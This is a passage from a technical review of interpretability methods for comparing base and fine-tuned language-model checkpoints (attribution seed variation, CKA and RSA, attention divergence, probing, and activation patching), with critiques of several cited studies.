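$$\mathbb{E}\,(a-a')^2 = 2\sigma_a^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,(b-b')^2 = 2\sigma_b^2$$

Substituting these into the first equation gives

$$(\alpha-\beta)^2 = \mathbb{E}\,(a-b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\mathbb{E}\,(a-a')^2 + \mathbb{E}\,(b-b')^2\Big]$$

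The left side is the change due to fine-tuning. It is zero unless the before-and-after difference exceeds the average of the two seed differences. For example, if the average squared differences are 0.36 between before and after, 0.25 between fine-tuned seeds and 0.09 between base seeds, the two seed differences average 0.17. That leaves 0.36 − 0.17 = 0.19, whose square root is a change of about 0.44 in the score. Some base scores, such as the similarity of two sentences in an embedding model, don't involve a seed, so the last term is zero for them.

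The same comparison works for overlaps, although the subtraction is not exact because overlaps are not squared differences. The table applies this comparison to the averages from Zafar and colleagues, where the difference is 100% minus the overlap.

| Method | Difference between seeds | Difference after randomizing the classifier layers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 32% | 31% | −1 point |
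| Integrated gradients, norm | 44% | 50% | 6 points |
| SHAP | 35% | 71% | 36 points |

Only the SHAP scores clearly reflect the loss of the trained classifier layers. With the gradient norm, a researcher comparing one pair of models could not tell this drastic change from the effect of a new seed. The randomized models kept their encoders, so the figures don't measure how much the scores change when fine-tuning changes the encoder.

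The difference between seeds that serves as the minimum has to come from the same encoder, dataset and method. Suppose that the top tokens of a BERT model on SST-2 overlap by 50% before and after fine-tuning. With integrated gradients, two fine-tuning runs with different seeds overlapped by 53%, so the result is almost no evidence that fine-tuning had an effect. With SHAP, the two runs overlapped by 63%, and the 13-point gap deserves a closer look. Two RoBERTa runs on IMDB overlapped by only 36% with integrated gradients, so a before-and-after overlap of 50% would mean that the base and fine-tuned models shared more top tokens than two fine-tuned models did.

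Scoring more test texts does not make up for having too few seeds, because all the scores from one model share the random effects of its training run. A thousand reviews scored by two models still give only one comparison between seeds. Suppose that the score of "thin" has a standard deviation of 0.4 between seeds, both before and after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning shifts its average by 0.3. With one run of each kind, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.57, which is large enough to hide the shift. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 0.13, and the shift is clear. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), which uses SHAP to find words that make test questions harder for some groups than for others, fine-tuned each of its models again with a second seed. Two seeds are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few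 to measure the variation well.

Researchers can also reduce the variation. Black and colleagues averaged the outputs of several models, which doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. Madhyastha and Jain averaged a model's weights during training, which cut the standard deviation of its performance between seeds by 72% on average. Both methods change what the scores describe. An average of ten models may use words that no single model relies on much, and a model trained with averaged weights is different from one trained without them.

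If the method is faithful, a difference below the minimum may still reflect a real change in that particular checkpoint, and a company that has deployed the checkpoint has good reason to care about it. But the company cannot say that the training data caused the change, because fine-tuning on the same data with another seed might have produced a different change.

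## Comparing representations and attention before and after fine-tuning

A simpler method than ablation or attribution is to run the same texts through the base and fine-tuned checkpoints and measure how much the token vectors or attention patterns differ. This doesn't require a sentiment logit, which the base checkpoint lacks. In BERT, the largest differences are usually in the top layers. But a large difference is weak evidence that a layer matters for the task, and a 2026 study of decoders found that large changes often don't occur in the layers that are important for the task.

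### Measuring how far the vectors moved

Comparing two vectors number by number can exaggerate a change. If fine-tuning rotated every vector in a layer and later weights undid the rotation, the numbers would change even though the model's output stayed the same. Most measures therefore compare the relations between vectors.

For representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher collects the vectors of the same $n$ tokens from both checkpoints, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The next step is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens within each checkpoint. The RSA score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of similarities:

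$$\text{RSA} = \underset{i<j}{\text{corr}}\big(\cos(x_i, x_j),\; \cos(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced a related measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Put the vectors into tables $X$ and $Y$, one row per token, and let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ hold the dot products of all pairs. With the centring matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts averages, *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula as

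$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle HKH,\, HLH\rangle}{\lVert HKH\rVert\,\lVert HLH\rVert}$$

where $\langle A, B\rangle$ multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. CKA is thus the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating all the vectors or scaling them equally leaves it unchanged.

Centring can make a large difference. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and fine-tuning adds (3, 3) to each. The distances between them stay the same, so CKA is exactly 1. But the pairwise cosines change from 0, −1 and 0 to 0.96, 0.94 and 1.00, and the RSA score is only 0.74. A constant shift like this could come from a change in one of the layer's constant terms.

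Another measure, SVCCA, finds pairs of directions, one in each checkpoint's vectors, along which the tokens' positions correlate as strongly as possible. The SVCCA distance is one minus the average of these correlations. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) points out that SVCCA, unlike CKA, is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. If fine-tuning only stretched the vectors tenfold along the direction that separates positive from negative reviews, CKA would usually fall, but the correlations would stay at 1, apart from any effect of the weak directions that SVCCA discards first. SVCCA could therefore miss a change that makes reviews much easier to classify.

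### The top layers of BERT change most

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing (linking each word to the word it depends on grammatically). They applied RSA to 5,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences. They repeated BERT's pre-training three times and averaged over the resulting models so that the results wouldn't depend on one base checkpoint.

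The layers nearest the input hardly changed. After fine-tuning on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the base checkpoint. The SQuAD model resembled the base checkpoint through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. The parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

Fine-tuning changed the representations of texts from the training domain (MNLI and SQuAD examples) much more than those of Wikipedia sentences. A comparison that used only general text would therefore underestimate how much fine-tuning changed the film-review classifier.

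RSA doesn't show whether the changes affect performance, so Merchant and colleagues froze the bottom layers during fine-tuning. On MNLI, accuracy didn't fall significantly unless they froze the last two layers as well. SQuAD performance fell when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing needed more trainable layers. These results show how much of the network has to change for training to succeed, but ordinary fine-tuning may still make useful changes in the lower layers.

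In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 24 layers, then restored the base checkpoint's weights in one layer at a time. They used SVCCA distance to measure how much each restoration changed the last layer's vectors. Restoring any of the layers numbered 0 to 10 had little effect, while restoring later layers had more. SVCCA distance does not measure accuracy, so some of the larger effects may not have changed any predictions.

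They also compared attention patterns. Each row of a pattern is a probability distribution over tokens, so one can measure how far a row $p$ from the base checkpoint diverges from the corresponding row $q$ after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the symmetric Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence are

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{q_j}, \qquad \text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \quad m = \tfrac{p+q}{2}$$

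If a row changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.99, 0.01), the KL divergence is 1.61 with natural logarithms. For the reverse change it is 0.64, and the JS divergence is 0.19 either way. KL can grow without limit as $q_j$ approaches zero, while JS can't exceed 0.69.

Hao and colleagues averaged the JS divergence over tokens, heads and texts. Attention changed greatly in the last layers and little elsewhere, which agrees with Kovaleva and colleagues' finding in BERT-base.

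However, the last layers also differed most between two fine-tuning runs with different seeds. On MRPC, the smallest of the datasets in this test, the two runs' attention patterns began to diverge at layer 9. Some of the change in the top layers therefore depends on the seed rather than the task. Hao and colleagues report the two comparisons separately and don't estimate how much of the change remains after allowing for the seed.

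### What fine-tuning preserves

Probing tests whether vectors still contain a particular kind of information. A researcher freezes the encoder, trains a small classifier on its vectors to predict a label such as a word's part of speech, and tests the classifier on new texts. Merchant and colleagues did this before and after fine-tuning, and also probed two controls, the vectors that enter the first layer and the output of a BERT with random weights. The table gives the base checkpoint's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall, here out of 100) and the other models' differences from that score.

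| Label | Base | Input vectors only | Random BERT | MNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −13.61 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Type of phrase | 84.35 | −24.13 | −12.88 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.87 | −13.57 | −15.04 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Relation between two names or nouns | 79.50 | −20.68 | −40.53 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

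Merchant and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves most linguistic information. They describe the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs (±0.7), but several changes are three to six times that size. Even those losses are small compared with the losses in the controls, so the conclusion still holds.

A second kind of probe looks for grammar in the distances between word vectors. It learns a matrix $B$ such that

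$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$$

approximates the number of steps between words $i$ and $j$ in the sentence's grammatical tree. This probe improved after fine-tuning on parsing, from about layer 5 upwards, and got slightly worse after MNLI and SQuAD.

A successful probe shows that information is available in a model's representations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The fine-tuned film-review classifier might keep all of BERT's grammatical information and still classify reviews by their adjectives alone.

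*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines how the vectors for different labels are arranged. The method groups vectors into clusters, each with only one label, so that the regions the clusters span don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, linear boundaries can separate the labels.

In a two-layer BERT, the part-of-speech vectors formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, but accuracy rose only from 90.76% to 91.67%. A large change in geometry can therefore accompany a small change in performance. In BERT-base, the labels on four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning pushed them further apart.

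Fine-tuning on one task could also bring the vectors for another task's labels closer together. Zhou and Srikumar tested how well BERT-base's vectors distinguished 40 functions of prepositions, such as marking a place or a time.

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in a label's distance to its nearest neighbour | Accuracy on preposition functions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| Preposition functions | +5.29 | 89.58% |
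| Preposition roles, a similar task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training on it encourages the model to erase the differences between them. Merchant and colleagues' finding that information survives fine-tuning therefore depends on the task. A sentiment classifier might lose the distinctions that don't affect the sentiment label.

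Zhou and Srikumar also correlated the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning. The correlation stayed above 0.5 even in the higher layers, which they informally describe as changing only "slightly". That seems to understate the change, because a correlation of 0.5 means that the old distances account for only a quarter of the variation in the new ones, and the measure doesn't capture changes within a cluster.

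### Negation and a task with arbitrary labels

None of these measures shows why a head's attention changed. In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) hypothesized that some heads make words within the scope of a negation attend to the negation cue. In "I had given him no sign of my occupation", the cue is "no", and its scope is the words it affects.

They treated each head as a classifier that places a word in the scope if the word's largest attention weight falls on the cue. In the base checkpoint of BERT-base, the best of the 144 heads was head 4 in layer 8, with an F1 of 53.8. Placing every word in the scope gives an F1 of 50.7, so the head's advantage on that measure is small, but its precision was much higher, at 76.2% compared with 34.0%.

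Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned the model to mark negation scope in Sherlock Holmes stories. Training on these texts for any task could increase attention to negation cues, so they added a control task with the same inputs. They arbitrarily assigned each vocabulary word to one of two classes, and the model had to memorize the assignments. They ran each task ten times.

| Heads | Base checkpoint | After the control task | After the negation task |
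|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, best head | 53.8 | 53.1 ± 6.7 | 67.7 ± 7.9 |
| BERT-base, average | 9.0 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
| BERT-large, average | 5.9 | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 8.0 ± 2.3 |

Fine-tuning BERT-large on the negation task raised its heads' average F1 from 5.9 to 8.0, but fine-tuning it on a control task, memorizing arbitrary labels, raised it just as much. The before-and-after comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the heads learned about negation. Only BERT-base and RoBERTa-base improved more on the negation task than on the control.

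Zhao and Bethard also checked whether the same heads did well on a second dataset, which contains product and film reviews annotated under different rules. In BERT-base, the rank correlation between the heads' scores on the two datasets (Kendall's tau) was 0.415 before fine-tuning, 0.409 after the control task and 0.516 after the negation task. The increase after the negation task makes it less likely that the heads merely adapted to the style of the Holmes stories.

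Another possible explanation is that some heads learned to attend to whatever word is in curly brackets. During fine-tuning, the researchers put these brackets around the negation cue to show the model where it was, and they help with the negation task but not the control task.

The heads that were best at detecting negation before fine-tuning didn't improve the most. In BERT-base, the correlation between a head's initial F1 and its gain averaged 0.085, and in the other three models it was slightly negative. A researcher who looked only at the heads that changed most would have missed some that already detected negation well.

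### What a difference between attention maps can mean

Comparing attention patterns is worthwhile only if the patterns reflect how a model reaches its output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they largely don't. In their experiments, attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based importance scores. Shuffling a trained model's attention weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by search, could also leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

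In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) erased attention weights and checked whether the model's decision changed. Larger weights tended to have more effect, but there were many exceptions, and rankings based on gradients often predicted the effect better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of parts of the input.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention correlates weakly with other importance scores but rejected the argument based on alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Many sets of weights can lead to the same yes-or-no answer, so the existence of others doesn't make the model's own weights meaningless, and attention can be one explanation among several.

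In tests on LSTMs with a single attention layer, replacing the learned attention weights with equal ones barely affected performance on some datasets. On news articles about world affairs and business, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that dataset can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. Across eight training seeds, attention was quite stable on film-review sentences but varied a lot on one class of medical records.

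Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. On IMDB reviews, this network had an F1 of 0.905 with the LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with alternative weights from a model trained to make the same predictions with different attention. The LSTM's weights therefore carried useful information about which words matter. On records of anaemia patients, however, the alternative weights did just as well (0.932 against 0.931).

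Both sides have a point, and for comparing checkpoints the structure of a head shows where each one applies. Write $a_j$ and $v_j$ for the attention weight and value vector of token $j$ in the base checkpoint, and $a'_j$ and $v'_j$ for those after fine-tuning. The change in the head's output at one position is

$$\sum_j a'_j v'_j - \sum_j a_j v_j = \sum_j (a'_j - a_j)\,v_j + \sum_j a'_j\,(v'_j - v_j)$$

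A divergence between attention patterns depends only on the attention weights $a$ and $a'$. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two tokens with identical value vectors, and fine-tuning swaps the weights. The KL divergence is 1.76, but the head's output doesn't change. If fine-tuning instead reverses the sign of every value vector and leaves the attention weights unchanged, the divergence is zero but the output changes sign.

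*Order in the Court* (2021) lists a partial remedy: considering the size of the value vectors as well as the attention weights. But vectors in the upper layers mix information from many words, so more attention to the position of "superb" doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder uses that word more.

### Layers that change and layers that matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) compared the size of representational changes with a measure of causal importance. They fine-tuned all the weights of four decoders: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The six datasets covered sentiment (SST-2 and Yelp), question answering (SQuAD and CoQA) and English-to-French translation (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

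For each layer $\ell$, they compared matching rows of the two checkpoints' attention patterns and averaged the KL divergence:

$$\Delta A_\ell = \underset{h,\,k,\,i}{\text{mean}}\;\text{KL}\big(p_{hki}\,\|\,q_{hki}\big)$$

Here $p_{hki}$ is the row for position $i$ of text $k$ in head $h$ of the base checkpoint, and $q_{hki}$ is the same row after fine-tuning. The average is taken over each text's positions, then over the texts, then over the layer's heads. To measure importance, they used attribution patching on the connections, or edges, between the fine-tuned model's components. For sentiment, the second version of each text masked the words that most strongly indicated the sentiment, such as "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film". They kept the 400 edges with the highest scores and summed those scores within each layer.

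Importance was concentrated in fewer layers than attention change was. Li and colleagues measured this concentration with an entropy that is 0 when one layer accounts for the whole total and 1 when all layers contribute equally. The entropy was 0.40–0.74 for importance and substantially higher for attention change. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones. The representations, compared using CKA, changed most in the last tenth of each network.

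The change in attention also varied greatly between models. The average KL divergence was roughly 7–10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0–1 in Llama-2-7B, which Li and colleagues see as a sign that smaller models change more. A value of 7 is extreme. At that value, if the base checkpoint gave one token all the attention, the fine-tuned one would give it less than 0.1%. Because KL divergence has no upper limit, a few near-zero weights can dominate the average. Size may not be the reason for the difference, since the two models also differed in generation, batch size and number of passes over the data.

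The 400 edges appear to matter. With only these edges active, the models kept at least 90% of their performance. Replacing the edges' values with those from the masked texts lowered performance by 79–86%. Doing the same to 400 random edges lowered it by 44–67%, which was a smaller drop in every case but still large enough that much of the effect did not depend on which edges were chosen. The random edges also came from the whole network rather than from the same layers as the chosen ones.

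Many of the edges may serve language processing in general. In GPT-2 Small fine-tuned on Yelp, the top edges for Yelp and SST-2, both sentiment datasets, overlapped by 45.25%. The overlap between Yelp and Tatoeba, a translation dataset, was almost as large, at 42.75%.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on one task hurt performance on another task more when the two shared more of these components. When they froze the shared components during fine-tuning, performance on the second task improved in all nine combinations they report, by 2% to 84%. However, they don't report freezing an equal number of other components, which might also have reduced the damage.

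Their main finding fits the earlier example of a head that links adjectives to nouns, but the evidence has several weaknesses.

Li and colleagues describe the relation between change and importance as weak but give no correlation coefficient. They also compare whole layers, which can hide a strong relation between change and importance across individual heads. For example, if one important head in layer 5 changes by 3 and the other eleven don't change, while twelve unimportant heads in layer 11 each change by 0.5, the average change is 0.25 in layer 5 and 0.5 in layer 11. Layer 11 changes more on average, even though the head that changes most is the important one in layer 5.

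The two measures also cover different parts of a layer. The importance score includes the feed-forward parts, which appeared in the top edges more often than their number would predict. A layer could therefore rank high because a feed-forward part changed a lot, and its attention divergence wouldn't reflect that change.

The importance score is also an approximation, with the same errors as all attribution patching. Li and colleagues average an edge's effect over texts before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects can cancel. Michel and colleagues avoided this by taking the absolute value first. For sentiment, the masked words came from sentences of only 5–10 tokens that the fine-tuned model had classified correctly, so the scores may not hold for longer or harder texts. Li and colleagues report no repeated fine-tuning runs, so it isn't clear how much either ranking depends on the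 random seed.

None of the four models is an encoder. A BERT classifier has a new classifier layer that usually takes its input from a single position, which could change how the top layers adapt. The closest evidence for encoders comes from Hao and colleagues, who restored BERT's base weights layer by layer. They found that fine-tuning changed the lower layers little and that undoing those changes had little effect on the final vectors. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because restoring a layer tests whether its change matters, while Li and colleagues' score estimates whether the layer's connections matter at all.

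## Comparing ablation and attribution scores between checkpoints

Suppose "superb" has an attribution score of 0.9 at the base checkpoint and 2.1 after fine-tuning. The score may have risen because fine-tuning made the model rely more on the word, or because the researcher explained a different output number or used a different baseline input. Head ablation scores have the same problem. A difference in scores is evidence about fine-tuning only if the researcher measured both checkpoints in the same way.

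### Keeping the measurement the same

Both checkpoints should receive the same reviews, split into the same tokens, with dropout off. The scores should also be computed for the same output quantity, such as the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit, even for reviews on which the checkpoints disagree. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on language models, makes a shared measurement the first of ten requirements for explaining a change between checkpoints.

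A researcher should also use the same baseline input, such as a sequence of mask tokens, for both checkpoints. Fine-tuning can still change the model's output on that baseline, so the researcher should report this output for both checkpoints along with the token scores.

For head ablation, using the same replacement rule at both checkpoints usually matters more than using the same replacement number. Suppose a head outputs 1.5 on positive reviews and 0.5 on negative ones before fine-tuning, and 3.5 and 2.5 after. Replacing its output with its average at each checkpoint (1 before, 3 after) removes the same signal of ±0.5. Zeroing the output removes much more after fine-tuning, because it also removes the average, which has grown from 1 to 3. Putting the old average of 1 into the fine-tuned model would be worst, since later layers may have adapted to values around 3.

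### An output number for the base checkpoint

The base checkpoint has no sentiment logit, but one can be added by freezing the encoder and training a linear classifier on its vectors. The scores then depend on the classifier as well as the encoder. If longer training doubles the classifier's weights, every raw attribution of the logit difference doubles, even though no prediction changes. The base checkpoint's classification token is also a poor summary of the sentence, so averaging the token vectors may work better.

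The researcher can treat the checkpoints alike by also training a new linear classifier on the frozen fine-tuned encoder, with the same data and settings. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend the same design for probes. The researcher can then compare the new classifier with the fine-tuned model's own. If the two give very different token scores, the new classifier is a poor substitute.

Someone who hasn't fine-tuned the model yet can first train the classifier layer on the frozen base encoder, then freeze that layer and fine-tune only the encoder, so that both checkpoints have the same classifier weights. The drawback is that the results describe a model trained in this unusual way.

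A second remedy uses the output layer that BERT already has for predicting masked words. The researcher adds "It was" and a mask token to the end of the review, and uses the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" as the score. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of output for most of its fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base, and reached 92.3% accuracy on SST-2. If fine-tuning trains the masked-word score, the same score can be compared before and after. If fine-tuning trains a separate classifier layer instead, the encoder changes but the masked-word layer does not, so a lower score may mean only that the layer no longer matches the encoder's output.

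Embedding similarity requires no output layer. It can measure how much closer a review's vector is to that of "A wonderful film" than to that of "A terrible film". This is the natural choice for a search encoder, whose output is already a similarity. It is less suitable for a classifier, because classifier training does not require positive reviews to lie near a particular sentence. For the film-review model, the linear classifier on the frozen encoder is the best of these options.

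### Raw scores and shares

Suppose three tokens score (2, 1, 1) before fine-tuning and (4, 2, 2) afterwards. All the raw scores have doubled. Dividing each set by its total gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both times. The model's output has moved further from the baseline, but each token contributes the same proportion as before.

Shares can also change when a token's contribution doesn't, and they can hide a reversal.

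| Scores before | Scores after | Raw change | Shares before | Shares after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 4, 2, 2 | +2, +1, +1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 5 | 0, 0, +4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.625 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 0, 0, −2 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |

These shares use absolute values, so they don't show the change from 1 to −1, even though the token now supports the opposite class. Dividing by the signed total avoids this but gives very large shares when the scores nearly cancel. For example, the scores 2, 1 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so their "shares" are 20, 10 and −29.

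Head ablation scores are similarly ambiguous. If fine-tuning doubles the logit difference, the effect of removing each head may double without any head becoming more important relative to the others. It is best to report both the signed raw scores and each head's relative share.

### Attribution drift over five epochs

Attribution drift is the change in token attributions on fixed inputs from one checkpoint to another. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, measured it during the fine-tuning of two small encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, on SST-2 and QNLI. Each model trained for five epochs, with three seeds per setting. After each epoch, Dhayalkar scored the tokens of the same 500 validation texts with gradient times input, took absolute values and divided by their sum. Write $\tilde{E}_t(x)$ for the resulting shares in text $x$ after epoch $t$, $P$ for the set of texts and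 $\rho$ for the rank correlation. The drift is

$$D_t = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P}\Big[1 - \rho\big(\tilde{E}_t(x),\, \tilde{E}_{t-1}(x)\big)\Big]$$

A drift of 0 means the tokens kept their order in every text, and a drift of 1 means the old and new orders are uncorrelated on average.

Dhayalkar then looks for the epoch at which the explanations become stable, defined as

$$\text{RSP} = \min\Big\{t : \tfrac{1}{2}(D_t + D_{t+1}) \le \tau\Big\}, \qquad \tau = \text{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)$$

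The rule selected epoch 3 in every run, which the paper takes as evidence that attributions settle early. But the rule selects epoch 3 for any steadily falling curve. The middle two of the four values are then $D_3$ and $D_4$, so the median is $\tau = \frac{1}{2}(D_3 + D_4)$. At epoch 2, the average of $D_2$ and $D_3$ exceeds $\tau$ because $D_2$ is larger than $D_4$. At epoch 3, the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$ equals $\tau$, so the rule stops there.

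| Drift at epochs 2 to 5 | Threshold | Average for epochs 2 and 3 | Average for epochs 3 and 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Epoch 3 |
| 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 | 0.785 | 0.795 | 0.785 | Epoch 3 |

The attributions settle quickly in one example and hardly at all in the other. The paper also describes the rule in words, as drift staying below the threshold for consecutive epochs. If this meant that the drift in each epoch had to be below the threshold separately, every steadily falling curve would give 4 instead, because $D_3$ is above the threshold.

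Dhayalkar reports, based on the drift curves, that drift fell sharply early in training. A useful threshold for drift would have to come from outside the run. One option is the drift between two runs with different seeds at the same epoch, which would show when another epoch changes the attributions less than a new seed does.

The first drift value also compares epochs 1 and 2, so it misses the change from the base checkpoint to epoch 1, which may well be the largest. Comparing each epoch with the base checkpoint as well as with the previous epoch would capture that change and show whether later small changes add up to a large one. Gradient times input is a doubtful choice for these encoders, since it often missed the cues that Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT.

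In a second experiment, Dhayalkar added a cue to the start of 80% of the training texts, using one of two special tokens depending on the label. The validation texts had no cue. The cue's share of the attribution, measured on 200 training texts that contained it, peaked around epoch 3, while validation accuracy stayed high.

Dhayalkar's conclusion that attributions can reveal a shortcut that accuracy hides is partly right. The models' peak accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower with the cue than without it, with the largest drop for DistilBERT on QNLI (from 88.91% to 84.56%), so accuracy did reflect the problem. But someone who had trained only on the contaminated data would have had no clean result for comparison. It is also unclear whether the models relied on the cue less after the peak or only its share of the attribution fell. Deleting the cue at each checkpoint and measuring the change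 in the logits would show which.

### Attribution differences in two decoder studies

Ciaperoni and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5, a decoder with half a billion parameters, on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts about urgent symptoms, the share of answers that recommended urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model, fine-tuned on correct medical advice with the same settings, recommended urgent care in 36.6% of answers, which did not differ significantly from the original model's rate.

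On one representative prompt, integrated gradients gave "headache" the highest score in the harmful fine-tuned model. Subtracting the original model's scores showed that "mild" had gained the most, and this held for all three fine-tuning seeds. Much of the importance of "headache" was there before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model's scores alone would have given a misleading picture of what fine-tuning changed.

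This example shows why the base checkpoint matters, but one prompt can't establish a general pattern. Each prompt token's score is the sum of its contributions to the words of a generated response. If each model's scores are for its own response, subtracting them compares explanations of two different texts. Using both models to score the same response would avoid this.

Ciaperoni and colleagues themselves call the attribution difference mainly correlational. Besides a shared measurement, their requirements are that an explanation should

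- locate the change in particular parts of the model, and pick out differences that go with the change in behaviour;
- hold up under rewording and retraining, and be specific to the intervention;
- pass a causal test, and identify something that can reverse the change;
- establish when the change began, be traceable to data and settings, and separate correlations from causes.

A test on a larger decoder, Llama-3.1-8B, shows why a placebo is needed. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to a prompt made the original model recommend urgent care significantly more often, but it had little effect on the model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. A placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing hardly reacted to the warning either. The difference between the two fine-tuned models was −3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to 7.5. The interval is too wide to rule out a real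 difference, but the comparison gives no reason to attribute the weaker response to the medical data.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, followed a set of errors through the training of another decoder, Olmo-3-7B-Think. They collected cases in which an early checkpoint, taken after 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, failed to follow an instruction. For each case they found the first wrong token and an alternative that would have led the answer to follow the instruction. If a prompt forbids commas, for example, the pair might be a comma and "and". They then explained the logit difference between the same two tokens, given the same preceding text, at twelve later checkpoints.

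Fixing the text and the token pair makes the output number comparable across checkpoints. The preference for the wrong token declined steadily over training. Attributions changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and between steps 8,000 and 10,000, mainly for the task description and the words the model had already written.

But the cases were all failures at the first checkpoint, so some improvement would appear by chance. Suppose each case's logit difference varies independently between checkpoints, with all values from −2 to 2 equally likely. If a study keeps only cases above 1 at the first checkpoint, as Tan and colleagues' threshold requires, those cases average 1.5 there and about 0 at every later checkpoint. This effect would appear immediately after the first checkpoint, where the largest change was, so it can't explain the later drop. A second set of cases, chosen without regard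 to the first checkpoint's answers, would show how much of the early change is due to this selection.

Tan and colleagues also note that the attributions changed at about the same times as the logit differences. This is weaker support than it seems, because their LRP scores are shares of that same logit difference. When the difference becomes more negative, the scores normally do too.

### Moving activations between checkpoints

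A difference in scores doesn't show which internal change caused the difference in behaviour. Cross-model activation patching tests this more directly. The researcher runs both checkpoints on the same text and replaces a head's output in one with the same head's output in the other. With $m$ for accuracy or a logit difference, the share of the improvement that the patch transfers is

$$R = \frac{m(\text{base with patched heads}) - m(\text{base})}{m(\text{fine-tuned}) - m(\text{base})}$$

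*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with the decoder Llama-7B. The model read what each of seven boxes held, then had to name the object in one of them, as in "The apple is in Box F… Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B with LoRA and FLoat-7B without it, each got 82%.

In Llama-7B, 72 heads were enough to reach the model's full accuracy when all other heads' outputs were replaced with averages. Some of these heads pass on the position of the right object, and others use that position to fetch its name. The same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in the fine-tuned Goat-7B and 72% in the fine-tuned FLoat-7B. Patching the fetching heads' outputs from either fine-tuned model into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's full accuracy, so $R$ was about 1. Patching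 the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. They report that the 72 heads recover 88–89% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy, but much of that accuracy existed before fine-tuning. On their own, the 72 heads improved by 6 to 7 percentage points, compared with 16 for the full models, so they account for only about 40% of the gain. When they searched the fine-tuned models separately, Prakash and colleagues found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The additional heads appeared to perform the same functions. The mechanism may therefore be of the same kind, but it uses more than twice as many heads.

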